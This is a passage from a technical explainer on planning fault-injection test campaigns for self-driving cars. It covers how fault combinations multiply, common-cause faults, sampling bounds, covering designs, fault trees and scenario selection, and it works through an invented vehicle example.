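| 1 | 20 | 3,000 | 25 days |
| 2 | 190 | 427,500 | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 1,140 | 38,475,000 | 878 years |
| 4 | 4,845 | about 2.5 billion | about 56,000 years |

These totals are for one run per combination. If the simulator is flaky and each combination needs 60 repeats, simulating the single faults alone would take four years.

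Independent start times account for much of the growth. If both faults of a pair always start together, a pair has 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 settings and the campaign shrinks to 85,500 runs, which would take just under two years. The drone tool in *Avis* tests fewer start times by concentrating sensor failures around changes of flight mode, because the same failure at two moments within one mode probably has the same effect. It can also fail one sensor in one mode and a different sensor in a later mode.

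This shortcut would only partly work for the invented car, because gaps in detection within the same mode can end differently. Suppose the car's software releases the brakes whenever it loses the obstacle. A four-frame gap that begins 0.1 seconds after the car starts braking adds 7.8 m to the stopping distance and ends in a collision. The same gap a second into braking adds 5.6 m, and the car doesn't collide.

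### Whether two faults do more harm than one

Engineers could skip a pair of faults if the two together did no more harm than the worse one alone. The pairs to worry about are those where one fault disables the backup for the other. To find out whether two faults interact, engineers need four results for the same scenarios: the golden run (no faults), each fault alone, and both together. Published experiments seldom include all four.

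In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026), Tao, Jin and colleagues corrupted the camera, the lidar or both on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. For each route they picked one camera fault and one lidar fault at random and applied them to every frame. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. TransFuser is an established end-to-end driving model that combines both sensors. Tao and colleagues' own model, VG-SAF, estimates how reliable each part of the sensor data is and suppresses the damaged parts.

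| Driving model | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors weighted equally | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Every model scored lower with two faults than with one. This comparison leaves out the fault-free scores, so it can't show whether the combined loss was greater than the sum of the two separate losses. For TransFuser, that would be true only if the fault-free score were below 32.1 + 36.4 − 24.5 = 44.0. Even with that score, the answer would be uncertain, because TransFuser's results varied by about 7 points between repetitions. VG-SAF lost less than TransFuser when the second sensor also failed, but it had trained on the same types of fault, so it might lose more under unfamiliar ones.

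Tian and colleagues come closer to a full set of results, since they used only scenarios that the car handled safely without faults. Tilting the camera caused violations in 0.6 of 100 scenarios and tilting the lidar in 95.0. Misaligning both caused violations in 95.9, about the sum of the two. But the lidar fault alone already caused violations in almost every scenario, so adding the camera fault could hardly raise the total.

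*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* describes a hardware-in-the-loop test with a simulated petrol-engine car. The researchers delayed the engine-speed signal and froze the accelerator pedal signal in the same run. The car stopped behaving as intended after 170 seconds, briefly recovered its speed, and then failed again. The engine produced high torque to compensate for the false readings, and its temperature became unstable. In another run, they delayed only the pedal signal, which also upset the engine speed. Because they froze the pedal signal in one run and delayed it in the other, comparing the runs does not show what the engine-speed delay added.

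The robot arms give the clearest hint of an interaction between failures, because they seemed to need their position reading only after a camera had failed. Openpilot's combined radar and camera errors are weaker evidence, because the researchers attributed most of the hazards to the radar.

Injecting the same fault more than once also counts as a combination. Jha and colleagues found that whether a car can compensate depends on the number and timing of the injected faults, so a campaign that varies only the type of fault misses both effects.

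### Faults with a common cause

Many engineers skip pairs of faults because two independent faults rarely occur together. In the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), for example, a driving policy that copes badly with late detections causes an accident only if perception also fails. When the probability of perception failure was between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, making the policy worse at handling late detections had little effect on safety.

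The argument fails when one event causes both faults. Suppose the camera and the lidar each fail in 1 of 10,000 drives. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 1 drive in 100 million. If 5% of the camera failures come from strong light that also blinds the lidar, both fail in 1 drive in 200,000, which is 500 times as often.

ISO 26262 covers failures caused by several independent faults together, and safety engineers list dependent failures in a separate table. In *Efficient Exploration of Safety-Relevant Systems Through a Link Between Analysis and Simulation*, Chaari, Ecker and colleagues distinguish common-cause failures, where a single event causes several failures, from cascading failures, where one part's failure makes another part fail. The distinction matters when writing the fault model because strong light hits both sensors at the same moment, while an overheating computer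 may slow down the perception software minutes before it crashes the planner.

Some methods exclude simultaneous failures from the start. *An Innovative Technique for Fault Analysis of Electric Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines an FMEA with fault injection for a demonstrator vehicle, which it divides into seven subsystems. To avoid confusion, the analysis assumes that only one subsystem fails at a time. But a single 12-volt battery supplies both the control units and the sensors, so a weak battery could degrade several subsystems at once.

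Tian and colleagues combine 16 camera faults with 8 lidar faults, which gives 128 pairs, but their tool injects a pair only if the same environmental condition produces both faults, such as a headlight that overexposes the camera and dazzles the lidar. For the invented campaign, suppose 6 of the 190 pairs have a shared cause and the same start time. They need 6 × 45 × 10 = 2,700 runs, or 22.5 days, which is manageable compared with the time the single faults take.

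Engineers have few lists to choose such pairs from. Possenti and colleagues compared nine earlier surveys, benchmarks and tools for sensor faults. Three partially covered combined faults, and the other six did not cover them.

### Random samples and the bound after zero hazards

If the team only wants to know what share of the 427,500 pair runs would end in a hazard, it can simulate a random sample. The number of runs is

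n = z² × p(1 − p) / E²,

where E is the margin of error, p is the true hazard rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, so the team assumes the worst case of 0.5. For a margin of one percentage point, n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 runs, which take 80 days.

The number of runs needed hardly depends on the size of a large fault space, so 9,604 runs would also be enough for the 38 million triples. For a small space of N combinations, the number falls from n to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). The 3,000 single faults would still need 2,286 runs, so the team may as well run them all.

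The worksheet needs a rate for each pair, so a single average over all pairs can't fill in any of its rows. Estimating one pair's rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,820 of its 2,250 possible runs, and doing this for all 190 pairs would take most of the full campaign. A margin of ten points per pair is more realistic, at about 92 runs each, or 146 days in total.

Random sampling is also bad at finding rare hazards. Any particular combination has a 2.2% chance of being among the 9,604 sampled. If 20 of the 427,500 combinations are hazardous, the sample has a 63% chance of missing all of them.

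When a sample contains no hazards, the rate can still be above zero. The chance that n random runs all miss a hazard rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

After 300 runs without a hazard, as many as 1% of the combinations could still be hazardous. After 9,604 such runs, as many as 0.031% could be, or about 133 combinations. These limits hold only if the team drew the runs at random, not if an engineer picked them because they looked typical.

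The same rule explains why nobody can demonstrate safety by test driving alone. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day. If society accepts one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days, the acceptable rate is one per billion hours of driving. Showing that the cars meet this rate takes about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe.

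Engineers can get the same precision from fewer runs if they know where results are hard to predict. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, did this for bit flips in image-classification networks. They sort the numbers inside a network into ranges where flipping a given bit has a similar effect, and assign injections to each range in proportion to

W × √(r(1 − r)),

where W is how often values in that range occur and r is a risk score between 0 and 1. The score comes only from how much the flip changes the number, so they can calculate it from fault-free runs, before injecting anything. A range whose flips are almost certainly harmless or almost certainly harmful gets few injections. At the end, they weight each range's measured failure rate by W.

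For one small network, TreeFI's estimates could be checked against all 9,437,184 possible injections. An established sampling method needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours, while TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. TreeFI's estimates stayed within the target margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. The experiments cover single bit flips and count a changed image label as a failure, so they do not show that TreeFI would save as much when the failure is a collision.

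Driving has no risk score that takes as little compute. A team that corrupts recorded sensor data and simulates only the faults that change the network's output most can miss dangerous ones. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested 41 camera and 31 lidar corruptions on recordings and then on the live sensors of a Volkswagen Passat, which drove itself along a street with a 30 km/h limit. Some corruptions that looked mild on recordings led to lane departures or collisions on the street, and others that badly damaged the network's output hardly affected the driving.

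### Covering designs and fault trees

A covering design includes every pair of values from different factors in at least one run, without trying every full combination. In the invented campaign, 190 runs taking 38 hours are enough to pair every fault type with every other type, scenario, start time and severity. If a hazard depends on only two of these values, such as a silent lidar and a tilted camera, at least one run will reveal it.

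In 1,900 runs, every pair of fault types occurs in every scenario, and start times and severities vary from run to run. The runs take 16 days instead of almost 10 years, but they include only one of the 225 settings of each pair in each scenario. If a collision happens only with one exact setting of both faults in one scenario, the chance that the runs include it is 1 in 225.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how testers combine such designs with sampling. They first cover the intervals of all parameters, then draw exact values from each interval, often in the proportions found in real traffic. Some then group similar hazardous scenarios and keep only the centre of each group, which saves runs but can drop an unusual hazard at the edge of a group.

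Engineers can use a fault tree to choose pairs of faults by reasoning. The tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for an obstacle", and works backwards to the faults that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the faults below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. If the car brakes when either the camera or the lidar detects the obstacle, the failures of the two sensors are under an AND gate, and the pair belongs in the campaign.

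Chaari and colleagues convert failure tables, fault trees and tables of dependent failures into a list of faults and places to inject them. They estimate that this removes up to 60% of the manual work. They also point out that ordinary fault trees ignore the order and timing of faults, although some extended versions have gates for faults that occur in a particular sequence.

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* takes its pairs of faults from written safety requirements. One requirement states what the car must do if the throttle and brakes fail at the same time. A language model reads each requirement and picks one or two components to fail. The researchers allow no more than two at once, following ISO 26262. An engineer still chooses when the faults occur.

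Here are the options for two faults in the invented campaign, assuming that a fault tree yields 12 pairs:

| Choice of runs | Runs | Time on one machine | Hazards it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings of all pairs | 427,500 | 9.8 years | Those between the chosen settings |
| Both faults start together | 85,500 | 2 years | Those that need a delay between the faults |
| Pairs from the fault tree | 27,000 | 225 days | Those from pairs that nobody expected to matter |
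| Random sample | 9,604 | 80 days | Rare ones |
| Every pair in every scenario | 1,900 | 16 days | Those that need particular start times and severities |
| Every pair once | 190 | 38 hours | Those that also depend on the scenario |

A fault tree could have included the utility pole's four conditions only if somebody had already thought of them, whereas a covering design includes pairs even when nobody knows why they might matter. An engineer with three months could run the 3,000 single faults, the 1,900 covering runs and the 2,700 common-cause runs in about 63 days, and spend the remaining time repeating the hazardous cases.

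### Searches and faster runs

A search program uses the result of each run to choose the next, but it doesn't necessarily need fewer runs than a grid. Tian and colleagues' tool starts with four versions of a fault and continues until the best four stay the same for three rounds, so it needs at least a dozen or so runs per fault in each scenario. For 20 faults and 10 scenarios, that is about 2,400 runs or more, compared with 3,000 for the grid. But the search isn't limited to the grid's three severities, and it spends most of its runs near the dangerous values.

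The rule for counting violations also affects the worksheet. Tian and colleagues count a fault as causing a violation in a scenario only if more than five versions of that fault cause one. This excludes chance violations from a flaky simulator, but it also excludes hazards that occur only within a narrow range of fault severity.

Using more machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. On 100 machines, the full set of pairs would take 36 days and the triples 8.8 years. At an assumed $1 per machine-hour, the single faults would cost $600, the pairs $85,500 and the triples $7.7 million.

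Every injected run is identical to the golden run until its fault begins, so engineers can also save the golden run's state at that point and start the injected run from there. If the five start times are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes into a 12-minute run, this cuts simulation time by a third for single faults and a fifth for pairs. The simulator must be able to restore the exact state of the driving software as well as the car.

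Replacing the rendered images with a perception error model can cut computing time by a factor of 20, which would reduce the time for the pairs to about 180 days. However, faults can then no longer be injected directly into the camera or the network. Tests on the car's own hardware cannot run faster than real time, and the fault injection has to keep up. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco found that detailed models of snow and fog were too slow for live lidar data, so they kept each measured point with probability e^(−αd), where d is its distance and α the strength of the weather. At an α of 0.02 per metre, a point 50 m away is kept 37% of the time.

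### Where the scenarios come from

The 10 scenarios have been fixed so far, but the effects depend on them at least as much as on the faults. In one of DriveFI's scenarios, no fault was critical.

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) explains the three levels of detail that testers use for scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the car approaches a stationary obstacle". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as an obstacle that comes into view 30 to 130 m away. A concrete scenario has exact values, such as 40 m. A simulator can only run concrete scenarios, so someone has to pick the values.

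Engineers can take scenarios from a catalogue, search for the most dangerous ones, or sample them from recorded traffic. For the invented car at 20 m/s with four missed frames, each method gives a different effects entry. The last row is based on the assumption that all distances between 30 and 130 m appear equally often in the recordings.

| Source of the scenario | Distance to the obstacle | Effects entry |
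|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 40 m | Hits the obstacle at 4 m/s |
| Search | just over 33.3 m | Hits the obstacle at up to 9.8 m/s |
| Recorded traffic | 30 to 130 m | Turns 8% of encounters from a safe stop into a collision |

The catalogue makes the entry easy to compare between cars and software releases, because everyone runs the same scene. However, the results don't cover distances outside the catalogue, and developers can tune the software to the listed scenes.

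The entry from the search is a worst case, so it supports a high severity score but doesn't show how often such a scene occurs. Most research produces entries of this kind. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review with 21 practitioners, covers 16 papers on testing end-to-end driving, all of which focus on generating critical scenarios. The survey by Zhong and colleagues has a table of 22 studies from 2016 to 2020, and only two aim to estimate a hazard rate. The others look for dangerous cases or for the values at which a scene becomes dangerous.

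A search can also make scenarios too hard. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that as test cases become more critical, fewer driving policies can handle them safely, until none can. A car that fails such a test may be no worse than any other. In fault injection, a safe golden run guards against this by showing that the car can handle the scene without the fault. At 33 m, the invented car hits the obstacle even without a fault, so the search has to stop just above 33.3 m.

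How often a scenario occurs can be estimated only from recorded traffic, and the recordings need to be representative. Tian and colleagues generate scenarios from real driving data and, to keep them realistic, require other vehicles to obey the speed limit and drive in the direction of their lane. These rules exclude speeding and wrong-way drivers, who also exist in real traffic.

Engineers can combine sampling and searching if they correct for the bias afterwards. In the example, only distances below 41.3 m matter. Suppose the team runs only distances between 30 and 50 m, which make up a fifth of the recorded encounters. The fault causes a new collision in 40% of these runs, and the team multiplies by 0.2 to get the 8% rate for all encounters. This takes 369 runs for a margin of one percentage point, compared with 2,827 runs over the full range. The team could be wrong that the fault causes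 no new collisions in the other four fifths, so it should run some of those encounters too.

Experiments comparing the methods usually count the hazards each one finds, which favours searching. The search in *AV-FUZZER* found far more crashes than random variation, and Tian and colleagues' search found more violations than random versions of the same faults. These results are good evidence that a search finds problems sooner, but the experiments do not test which method gives the most accurate effects entry.

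The choice of what to vary limits all three methods. Zhong and colleagues sort the parts of a scenario into five layers: the road, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as construction sites, other road users, and weather and light. Of the 22 studies from 2016 to 2020, 20 vary the other road users. None is listed as varying temporary changes, the layer involved when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

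### What a campaign may claim

A coverage claim is meaningless unless the engineers state what the percentage is a share of. If the invented team runs all 3,000 single-fault combinations, it covers 100% of its single-fault grid but no pairs of faults. If it adds the 1,900-run covering design, it also covers every pair of fault types in every scenario, but only 0.4% of the pair settings. A report that gives only the 100% figure would be correct but would mislead its readers.

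Even the 100% applies only to the values on the grid. Suppose the three severities are 1, 3 and 10 missed frames, and at 20 m/s the hypothetical car stops after 1 and 3 but crashes after 10. The campaign cannot show that the limit is 3, because it did not test 4. Values between two safe results can also be unsafe, especially when the software switches between modes.

Coverage has a different meaning in hardware safety, where diagnostic coverage is the share of a part's dangerous failures that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Injecting faults and counting alarms can help measure it, but a figure of 90% does not show how much of the fault space the engineers tested.

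For the invented campaign, the team could defensibly claim that it ran all 3,000 single-fault combinations once each, on a named software release in a named simulator, and found a stated number of hazards. If it also ran 9,604 of the 427,500 pair runs, drawn at random, and found no hazard, it could add that fewer than 0.031% of all the pair runs are hazardous, at 95% confidence. That percentage treats every combination as equally likely, so it isn't the probability of a hazard on the road. No campaign can give a percentage of all possible failures, since nobody knows how many are missing from the list.

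The claim also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If the hypothetical team released new software weekly, as Apollo did at the time of the DriveFI study, it would need four machines running day and night to repeat the 3,000 single-fault runs for each release, and 509 machines to repeat the runs for all pairs of faults.
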